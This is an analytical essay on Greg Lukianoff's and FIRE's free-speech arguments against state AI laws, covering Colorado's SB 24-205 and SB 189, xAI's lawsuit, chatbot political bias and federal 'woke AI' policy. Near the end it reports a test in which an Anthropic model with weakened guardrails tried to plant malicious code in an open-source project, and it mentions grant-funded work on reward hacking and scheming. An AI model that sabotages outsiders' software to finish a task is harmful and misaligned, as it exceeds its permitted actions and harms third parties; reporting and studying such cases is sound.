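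The three authors based their cost estimate on the European Union's AI Act, which they consider the model for the state bills. Like Colorado's law, it puts extra duties on high-risk uses. They cited a Center for European Policy Studies estimate that compliance could add as much as 17% to a company's AI spending, with 5 to 15% more typical. That estimate was made before ChatGPT existed, when most systems did one job. They suggested that the true figure might therefore be higher, which is plausible, since a general chatbot has far more uses to assess. But the estimate concerns a different law with different duties and exemptions, so it gives only a rough idea of what complying with Colorado's would have cost. High compliance costs also aren't evidence that models would become less truthful.

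The authors also trace the state bills to the Biden administration, especially its 2023 executive order on AI, and predict that the bills' bias would probably lean toward "social justice fundamentalism". Biden's order directed federal agencies and did not require any state to legislate. A Republican wrote the Texas bill that the authors criticized at greatest length, so the politics were more mixed than they imply. They concede that the pressure could come from the right as easily as from the left.

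### A résumé filter and a chatbot

A résumé filter and an advice chatbot are very different cases, but Lukianoff and Goldstein list them together as though the laws would make both dishonest.

In 2014 Amazon began building an AI to review résumés and trained it on ten years of past ones, as the legal scholar Nita Farahany recounts. The system learned to mark down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and Amazon abandoned it. If an employer in Colorado had used such a filter to reject people, SB 24-205 would have required the employer to check it for discrimination every year and the developer to disclose the risks it knew about.

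It's hard to see how removing that penalty teaches a machine to lie. The filter had learned whom Amazon used to hire, which is not the same as who would do the job well. A harder case is a filter that marks down applicants with long gaps in employment. Suppose gaps do predict that people will leave early, but the rule rejects many more mothers than fathers. The law could then make the filter's predictions less accurate by leading the employer to drop the rule. Even then, the employer would be giving up a useful criterion, and nobody would have to make a false statement.

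A student might ask a chatbot whether men and women differ in average upper-body strength, or why arrest rates differ by race. The answer is speech on a matter of public interest, and an evasive answer would be a loss. SB 24-205's duty of care did not cover it, because answering a student's question is not a decision about anyone's job or loan. The chatbot's developer would only have had to make sure that users knew they were talking to a machine, unless that was obvious. TRAIGA doesn't cover the answer either, unless the developer intended unlawful discrimination. Both laws also provide that they impose no duty that infringes free speech, but such a clause helps a company in court more than it helps an engineer decide how a model should answer.

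One provision in Colorado's law does support Lukianoff's suspicion. It exempted chatbots that provide information if their usage policy banned content that is "discriminatory or harmful", but it did not define either kind of content. A cautious company might adopt such a policy and enforce it broadly. The company would have gained almost no legal benefit, because the exemption did not cover a chatbot that was a substantial factor in a consequential decision, and any other chatbot was not high-risk anyway. Still, by mentioning a content policy in the statute, the legislature hinted at what it would like companies to do.

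The two cases can also overlap. An employer might paste 200 applications into a general chatbot and ask for a ranking. Under SB 24-205 that use would have been high-risk, because the law covered any AI-generated content about a person that served as a basis for the decision. A developer that sold its chatbot to recruiters would have had a reason to adjust the model, which also answers the student. This is the most plausible way for a discrimination law to affect ordinary answers. But the developer would have had simpler options, such as removing names before ranking or selling a separate hiring tool.

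Lukianoff and his co-authors do not identify any model whose answers changed because of these laws. Colorado's 2024 law could not have supplied much evidence because it will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026), although companies may have made changes in anticipation. Lukianoff and Goldstein used examples from universities instead. They described how Harvard colleagues shunned the economist Roland Fryer over his research on police shootings, and argued that campuses have long stretched anti-harassment rules to punish offensive speech. That history, which FIRE knows well, makes it believable that nervous institutions would overreact. But unlike campus speech rules, which apply directly to what people say, these laws apply to decisions about jobs and housing.

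### Audits or lawsuits afterward

Lukianoff argues that existing law already forbids discrimination. The spring essay cites a 2023 statement by four federal agencies that their powers apply to automated systems as they do to anything else. It also quotes Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that there is "no AI exemption".

Supporters of audits can reply that a right to sue is of little use to people who don't know what happened to them. A rejected applicant may never learn that software screened her résumé, let alone that it rejected women twice as often as men. An annual assessment or a notice could give her, or the attorney general, the evidence needed for a discrimination claim. *Developments in the Law*, in the Harvard Law Review, also finds gaps when courts extend older discrimination law to AI.

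Federal enforcement has weakened since Lukianoff made his argument. In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded the disparate-impact part of its rules under Title VI, which bars discrimination by organizations that receive federal money. Banks et al. (2026) see a longer-term threat in the Supreme Court's view that the Constitution requires colorblindness, which could invalidate laws that merely permit organizations to respond when AI produces unequal outcomes. They want to strengthen disparate-impact law for algorithms. Other federal and state laws still apply, but the 2023 statement is now poor evidence of what federal agencies will do.

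Lukianoff's two main claims are also in tension. If existing law already makes employers liable for the unequal results of their software, then the incentive to distort outputs already exists, and Colorado's law would have added little to it. The law could have added a great deal only if existing law was incomplete. His best answer is that existing law mostly applies after the harm and to the person who discriminated, while Colorado's law added paperwork in advance and duties for developers. That is a reasonable objection to the paperwork, but it makes his prediction that the law would make AI dishonest less convincing.

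Colorado lawmakers considered Lukianoff's preferred solution in a draft bill, the *Technology-Neutral Anti-Discrimination Clarification Act of 2026*. It would have replaced SB 24-205 with a declaration that discrimination is just as illegal when it is done with software. The legislature instead delayed SB 24-205 from February to June 30, 2026.

### xAI's lawsuit and Colorado's second law

On April 9, 2026, xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, to halt the state's AI Act. Its six constitutional claims included one that closely matched Lukianoff's argument. According to the complaint, as quoted in Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act*, the law would make xAI "abandon its disinterested pursuit of truth" and promote the state's views on racial justice. A week later, Lukianoff and Thierer cited the suit approvingly in their essay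 on China and described the law as a possible "backdoor" for pushing AI toward approved conclusions.

Briana Titone, a sponsor of SB 24-205, told The Colorado Sun that the law was "about consequential decisions, not about freedom of speech". The law's text supports her for most of what Grok does. xAI has a stronger argument about an exemption in the law's definition of discrimination, which let a company use AI solely to widen its pool of applicants in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The state therefore approved of one reason for treating groups differently and disapproved of others. But the exemption concerned whom a company recruits and didn't require Grok to say anything in particular about diversity.

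The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on April 24 but did not adopt the free-speech argument. It claims that Colorado violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparities while excusing discrimination meant to promote diversity. If a court accepts that claim, states will have less room to address unequal results, but the court could rule without deciding whether AI outputs are speech.

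Three days later, with both sides' agreement, a magistrate judge suspended enforcement. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same session, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *xAI v. Weiser*. xAI has until 28 days after the state adopts final rules to request an injunction, and Weiser may not pursue violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on that request.

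Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, usually called SB 189, on May 1. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on May 14. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News (2026) that the first had been "pretty aggressive".

SB 189 drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), describes the remaining rules for tools that materially influence a consequential decision. Developers must document how their tools should and shouldn't be used. Deployers must tell people that they are dealing with such a tool and, within 30 days of an adverse decision, explain the tool's role in plain language. The person can then correct wrong data and ask a human to reconsider. If someone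 sues under existing discrimination law, SB 189 governs how a court divides fault between developer and deployer.

This is much closer to what Lukianoff asked for, since liability for discrimination now rests on existing law and developers will have no new duty to equalize results. It also keeps the notices that make existing law usable by telling rejected applicants that software played a part. These notices are as factual as the training-data disclosures that xAI has so far failed to block in California, though xAI could still object to the notices as compelled speech.

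The new duties begin on January 1, 2027, unless the lawsuit delays them. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) scheduled an October 26 hearing on draft rules. As of mid-November, the docket showed no injunction request and no ruling. The National Law Review reported that SB 189 makes many of xAI's claims moot, so the court may never decide whether the original law violated the First Amendment.

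### National rules

Lukianoff, Thierer and Ball also wanted Congress to act. In a 2025 essay, they favored a national framework to stop state and local rules "from going too far". They quoted an article in which Thierer had urged Congress to preempt, or override, state AI laws that burden interstate commerce and speech. If Congress would not do that, Thierer wanted a "learning period" with limits on new federal and state AI mandates. He would have left some traditional areas, such as education and law enforcement, to the states.

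FIRE's John Coleman sounded more wary in 2026, when he wrote that "consistency isn't the same as constitutionality". The two positions are compatible. Preemption determines which government makes the rules, but the First Amendment limits all of them, so a federal law that censored chatbots would be no more lawful than state laws that did the same. But the positions differ in emphasis, and Coleman's warning fits better with Lukianoff's 2024 testimony against letting a few people decide which ideas are acceptable. A national framework would give that power to one set of officials, and the current administration has already ordered agencies not to buy AI it considers "woke". Thierer's pause avoids this problem because it would also restrain the federal government.

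Congress came close to pausing state AI laws in 2025. Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium in a budget bill and later shortened it to five years, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Lukianoff and Goldstein reported the vote three weeks later without saying whether they regretted the removal, but warned that conflicting state laws could lead companies to withdraw services from some states, as some adult websites have done in response to age-check requirements.

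Forty state attorneys general from both parties opposed the moratorium, objecting mainly that Congress would remove state protections without replacing them. That objection is stronger now that federal agencies are retreating from disparate-impact enforcement. The case for urgent federal preemption is also weaker because Texas abandoned its strictest bill, Virginia's governor vetoed a similar one, and Colorado repealed its law before it took effect, all without an act of Congress. Colorado acted under some federal pressure, but Polis, Weiser and other Democratic leaders had asked for a delay in May 2025, as xAI (2026) noted in its complaint.

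In December 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In it, he singled out Colorado's law and warned, much as Lukianoff had, that it might force models to produce false results. The administration released a framework for federal legislation in March 2026, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. In their April 2026 essay, Lukianoff and Thierer complain about the "patchwork" of state laws but do not discuss the order. They also tell conservatives not to build "a right-coded censorship machine to fight a left-coded one", which would be a reason to read any federal bill closely before welcoming it.

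An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The administration needs a statute from Congress or a win in court, but the threat of losing federal money can influence a state sooner. Governor Greg Abbott signed TRAIGA, the Texas Legislature's *House Bill No. 149* (2025), in June 2025, while the moratorium was still before the Senate. In an attached statement, he said he would instruct Texas agencies to protect the state's federal funding if federal law barred states from enforcing AI rules.

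## Chatbot bias, official pressure and AI safety rules

Lukianoff blames chatbot bias on more than state laws. In 2024 testimony, he traced chatbots' existing bias to the expert class. He also complained that AI programs flag or refuse questions on prohibited topics, and compared this to campuses that had punished people for reading about racism.

In a later, better-known example from February 2024, Google's Gemini produced images of America's Founding Fathers as Black men and women, and of racially diverse Nazi soldiers, according to the newsletter Public. No law required those images, so they support Lukianoff's view that developers' choices can distort outputs. They are weak evidence of how a chatbot would answer a question on taxes or abortion.

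### How biased are chatbots?

Many researchers have measured political bias by giving chatbots the political quizzes that people take online. David Rozado, a computer scientist, found that after fine-tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, the models' scores formed a bell curve centered left of the middle. No model's score was extreme, according to *How Chatbots became Political*. But these quizzes are themselves biased, and few users ask a chatbot to pick from a fixed set of answers. Rozado therefore combined four methods in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a later study for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank.

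Andrew Hall of Stanford and two co-authors asked users what they thought of chatbots' answers on contentious topics. Both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning bias, Harrison (2025) reported for Stanford's business school. Because Democrats saw it too, the result is hard to dismiss as partisan grievance, although an answer can sound left-leaning and still be accurate.

The Washington Post ran its own test in June 2026, using political questions designed by researchers. The results suggested "clear political leanings", according to a passage quoted in Racket News' *Humans, Unite*. One left-leaning model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, argued against the death penalty, which most Americans support. According to the copy of the article in Jewish World Review, Google said it could not reproduce the one-sided answers, and Anthropic said the test did not reflect how most people use its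 products.

The companies publish more flattering numbers. Anthropic has rated one of its models 94% for "even-handedness", and OpenAI says its newer models show 30% less political bias. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* points out that nobody has agreed on a standard for a trustworthy system, so those figures are hard to compare. The evidence that chatbots lean left is fairly good, but it doesn't establish by how much.

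Lukianoff's explanation for the bias is less certain. DeepSeek's staff presumably did not pick up their politics on American campuses, yet their model showed the same bias. The text that models learn from may matter more than the views of the people who train them. A version of his claim could still hold, since academics and journalists write a good deal of that text.

### Rival models or a neutrality rule

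In their April 2026 essay for the R Street Institute, Lukianoff and Thierer agree with conservatives that many models reflect "elite biases". They want rival models to compete and criticize one another, and they warn against a "right-coded censorship machine".

A neutrality rule would be hard to enforce. On the death penalty, for example, a neutral chatbot might refuse to give an opinion, present both sides at equal length, or take the view most Americans hold. Each is an editorial choice, and under a mandate an official would make that choice for every company. Equal space would also be a poor rule when the evidence is lopsided, as it is on whether vaccines cause autism.

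FIRE applied this reasoning in Texas, where Capriglione's rewritten bill at first banned AI that "intentionally results in political viewpoint discrimination". FIRE's staff objected that the bill did not account for *Moody*, in which the Supreme Court had raised serious First Amendment concerns about similar rules for social media.

Competition has a weakness too, because rivals may share the same bias. Musk built Grok after complaining that ChatGPT was "woke", but a study mentioned in Racket News found heavy political bias in several AI search tools, including Grok. Lukianoff has a better argument in the Stanford work, which found that users placed more trust in models prompted to take a more neutral stance. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to reduce bias without an official telling them to.

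### Missouri's threat to OpenAI

In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, threatened to investigate OpenAI because ChatGPT had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey called the answer "objectively" wrong, citing Trump's decision to move the US embassy to Jerusalem, the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states, and Trump's Jewish relatives. He treated the ranking as a misrepresentation to consumers, much like a false advertisement.

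FIRE called this jawboning, or informal government pressure on a private company to suppress or change speech. Its staff noted that Bailey had represented Missouri in *Murthy v. Missouri*, where he argued that the Biden administration had violated the First Amendment by pushing social media companies to remove posts about COVID-19. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* quotes him as saying he was resisting a "new wave of censorship targeted at our President", a description that treats a private company's unflattering opinion of the president as censorship of him.

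Bailey's facts could support a higher ranking for Trump, but the ranking would still be an opinion, because people will disagree about what should count. Ari Cohn, FIRE's lead counsel for technology policy, had explained the legal difficulty a few months earlier in FIRE's *So to Speak Podcast Transcript*, while discussing a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into social media moderation. He said that consumer protection law protects reasonable expectations, and that terms such as "hate speech" are too subjective to create a definite one. The same is probably true of a promise that a chatbot is "balanced". But if a company invented its score on a bias test, a state could check the claim and punish the lie without judging how presidents should be ranked.

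Bailey never sued. FIRE's staff wrote that his threat "no doubt" put considerable pressure on OpenAI, but they gave no evidence that the company changed any of its chatbot's answers. They also attributed OpenAI's policy of scanning conversations, and possibly reporting some to the police, to government pressure. They didn't show that any official had asked for it. Users may reasonably object to the policy, but the First Amendment offers them no remedy if OpenAI adopted it on its own.

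To address jawboning, FIRE proposes the SMART Act, which would require federal officials to disclose their communications with online services, including chatbots, about moderating content. This would help most with private calls and emails. It would have done little in Missouri, where a state official complained publicly. FIRE wants similar state laws, but disclosing a threat doesn't by itself reduce the pressure on the company.

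### The "woke AI" order

The same month, Trump signed an executive order on the AI that federal agencies buy. "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", he said, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025). The order requires any large language model the government buys to follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", as law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (2025).

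The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) is not itself neutral. It describes diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies in AI. In a news report republished by Jewish World Review, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology noted that the order rules out ideas such as critical race theory and unconscious bias but no right-leaning ones.

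The government has more freedom when it buys speech than when it regulates other people's. If the Department of Veterans Affairs buys a chatbot to explain benefits, it can insist that the chatbot stick to benefits, just as it can decide what goes in a leaflet. A law imposing the same limit on every chatbot would override the choices of developers and users. But the government cannot use a contract to control the rest of what a company says. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made groups adopt a policy opposing prostitution in order to receive federal money for fighting AIDS. An agency that refused to buy from a company because of what its public chatbot said about race could face a similar challenge.

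A federal purchasing rule could still affect other customers, because a company that trains one model for everyone might change it to win a federal contract. WCCB Charlotte's *Trump’s order to block ‘woke’ AI in government encourages tech giants*, an Associated Press story, raised this concern and compared the order to China's practice of fitting AI to the ruling party's values. That comparison goes too far for a purchasing rule, since a company can decline the contract or give the government's version separate instructions.

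R Street Institute's *Trump's Woke AI Efforts Should Focus on the Real Problem* concluded that the order was unlikely to conflict with the First Amendment. It said the order gives vendors some latitude, but warned that it doesn't define "bias" and that a later administration could interpret the word very differently. The article quotes Lukianoff saying that letting the government decide what the principles mean "is where things always get hairy". That comment is much milder than his criticism of Colorado, although Trump's order names the ideas it rejects and Colorado's law did not. The best defense of his milder response to the order is that Colorado's law would have applied to private business as well as government purchases.

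Jacob Mchangama, a senior fellow at FIRE who also runs a separate free-speech center, has criticized the administration more bluntly. He and Calvet-Bademunt accused it of pressing private companies to adopt its definition of acceptable views. They wrote after Anthropic's chief executive publicly defended the company against David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, who had accused it of "woke AI." Such an accusation is separate from any purchasing rule and can influence a company that has no federal contract.

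Governments can also use AI to find speech they dislike. Lukianoff told Congress that FIRE had raised concerns about federal funding for AI tools that target speech, including "microaggressions" (small, often unintended slights). He did not name any grants. Paying researchers to study offensive language doesn't silence anyone, but an agency with such a tool could search millions of posts and press platforms to remove what it found. Gibb argues in *Lukianoff's Blind Spot* that Lukianoff worries too little about public money, since federal support for universities already favors one class of knowledge producers. Gibb calls this a breach of the First Amendment's ban on an established religion, an argument unlikely to persuade a court. His practical point is stronger, because a government can influence what people learn without banning anything.

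### Open models and small grants

Lukianoff also worries about censorship by private companies. In May 2025 he wrote *Will AI Kill Our Freedom To Think?* for Reason with Brendan McCord, who founded the Cosmos Institute, a nonprofit that funds AI projects, and the Oxford researcher Philipp Koralus. The essay warns that AI could become a "shadow censor" that hides dissent through ranking rules nobody can see. They put companies' "safety-minded" decisions on the same spectrum as China's internet firewall. FIRE's lawyers defend a developer's right to make those decisions. The positions are compatible, because a company can have a legal right to a bad policy, but they mean the First Amendment cannot solve the problem the essay describes.

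Its main example is a child with asthma whose parents see only approved treatments in an AI search, although an off-label treatment, one that regulators have not approved for that use, would help. The example assumes the treatment works. A search that listed every unapproved remedy would also include dangerous ones, so a better system would show the treatment along with the evidence for and against it.

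The authors draw three principles from John Stuart Mill: people make mistakes, opposing views improve ideas, and even true beliefs need regular questioning. They want more openness about how models work, and they praise Meta for releasing Llama 3's weights, the numbers that make up the model. They also want users to be able to compare models and move their data between them. They do not ask for a law requiring any of this, so their proposals do not conflict with FIRE's objections to compelled disclosure.

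FIRE and Cosmos announced $1 million in cash and computing credits for open-source projects on the day the essay appeared. Grants typically range from $1,000 to $10,000, and recipients have 90 days to build a working prototype (FIRE, 2025). Cosmos Institute's *Introducing the First Cohort of AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* describes the first 27 winners, including TruthLens, which looks for censorship by comparing different models' outputs, and a project with Rozado on political bias. Cosmos Institute's *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* named 24 more builders, some in a general track. In 2026, Cosmos Institute's *Announcing 80 New Cosmos Grantees* listed 33 projects in the track it runs with FIRE, including a ledger of how models treat lawful but contested speech.

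These grants are far too small to fund a rival to ChatGPT. According to the Reason essay, computing costs put a true copy of Llama 3 out of reach for almost everyone. But the money can pay for better measurements, which the debate over bias badly needs. Several winners also work on problems that safety researchers care about. One built a test for reward hacking, in which an AI finds a way to score well without doing the task, and another is studying how extended conversations can lead models to scheme.

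### Is fear of AI a panic?

In his testimony, Lukianoff warned of a "regulatory panic", and he and Goldstein later described the push for algorithmic discrimination laws as a "moral panic". In TechFreedom's 2026 paper, Barthold similarly calls the alarm over AI the latest in a long line of panics about new communications technologies.

Lukianoff made his comparison with the printing press more specific in the spring 2025 essay for the R Street Institute. He, Thierer and Ball acknowledged that printing had led to a dramatic escalation in witch trials and two centuries of religious war, but still thought the gains were worth it. This is odd reassurance, because if AI could cause anything comparable, it would make sense to look for ways to prevent the harm and keep the gains. The comparison also applies only to AI as a way to spread ideas, and not to uses such as breaking into computers, which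 a printing press can't do.

Lukianoff has said little about AI catastrophe. He and Goldstein wrote that some supporters of discrimination laws seem to fear machines becoming smarter than people, but "We don't share that fear." They worried that such machines would have learned to bend the truth. Forcing companies to distort reality, they warned, would amount to programming Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. Lukianoff had said in 2024 that decentralized development would give people a better chance against Skynet.

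The worry about dishonesty is reasonable, since a powerful system that deceives people would be dangerous whatever its politics. Decentralization is a less convincing safeguard. It protects people from a single company or government with too much control, but it also gives capable models to more people who might misuse them.

### Rules on testing and incidents

Lukianoff's Reason essay and his articles with Goldstein and Thierer don't mention the main state bills on catastrophic risk. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to take safety precautions. Its successor, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027.

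These laws differ from a ban on certain answers. A company can test whether its model helps people make biological weapons, protect the model from theft and report a security failure without changing what the model says about Trump. Lukianoff's argument about distorted knowledge therefore applies to these laws only indirectly. A company that promises to prevent help with weapons might also make its chatbot refuse a student's question about how viruses enter cells. A regulator could reduce that loss by checking whether models also refuse harmless questions.

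His warning about a few companies dominating AI is also weaker here. Fortune (2025) noted that SB 1047 covered only developers of the largest models, whereas the first Texas bill applied to developers of any size. Exempting small companies gives them an advantage over big ones, although the law may burden them as they grow.

The compelled-speech argument reaches further, because a published safety framework is speech that the state requires. A report that someone stole a model states a plain fact, but a company's account of which catastrophic risks it takes seriously involves judgment, so a requirement to publish it is easier to challenge. Barthold applies the editorial-judgment argument to alignment objectives and guardrails, which could threaten a law that dictated either. EPIC's Megan Iorio took a more moderate view at a September 2026 panel hosted by the Congressional Internet Caucus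 Academy (2026), saying that some of what developers do is expressive but that not everything is speech. That seems right for these laws, since choosing how a chatbot discusses abortion is expressive, unlike locking a server.

Cohn made FIRE's most direct objection to early safety rules in the 2025 podcast, when he said lawmakers should "stop trying to anticipate problems before we know that they actually exist". By August 2026, at least one of those problems existed. *AI's Original Sin Is Written Into Its Training* (Olson, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model without its usual guardrails against hacking was working on a cybersecurity challenge from Britain's AI Security Institute. When normal methods failed, the model tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share software.

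The test used a deliberately weakened model, so it doesn't show that ordinary chatbots routinely attack outsiders. But it makes "panic" a poor description of a rule requiring companies to report such events. It also complicates Lukianoff and Goldstein's warning about laws that teach machines to lie, since the model tried to sabotage other people's software without a discrimination law encouraging it.

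Some conservatives also support regulation for reasons that go beyond chatbots' political bias. American Affairs' *Beyond Safetyism* (2025) describes a split between social conservatives, who value stability and order, and technology libertarians, who favor "permissionless innovation". Lukianoff and Thierer's advice to conservatives about censorship doesn't address worries about what AI might do to human life.

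### Would regulation help China?

In 2024 Lukianoff warned that America could lose its lead over foreign adversaries if it restricted programmers. He and Thierer later wrote that China makes its models avoid taboo subjects, and that a model trained to evade the truth on those subjects becomes less trustworthy on others. They fear that American states will make the same mistake. They also credit the First Amendment and Section 230 with helping to attract investment, and cite Stanford figures showing $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2025, compared with $12.4 billion in China.

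Those figures show a huge American lead in private money, but they don't show that regulation threatens it. According to the same source, 145 AI bills became law in the United States that year. Many were narrow, so their effect may have been small, and stricter laws could do more damage. The figures also leave out Chinese government spending.

Thierer added a recent example in the R Street Institute's *The Free Speech Stakes in the Global AI Race*. Zambia called off RightsCon, a large conference on technology and human rights, days before it was due to open in May 2026. The organizers said that Chinese diplomats had objected to the participation of Taiwanese groups. The cancellation is good evidence that China exports censorship and a reason to want American systems to spread, but it is irrelevant to whether a safety test in California would slow them down.

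Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt, who are also free-speech advocates, partly answer the China argument. Their center compared six jurisdictions and ranked the United States as the most protective of speech in generative AI. They think the federal government's campaign against "woke AI" threatens that lead, as do state laws, so a national policy would not necessarily protect it. Security rules could also help preserve the country's technical lead. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights from theft, and a Chinese competitor that stole those weights would save years of work.
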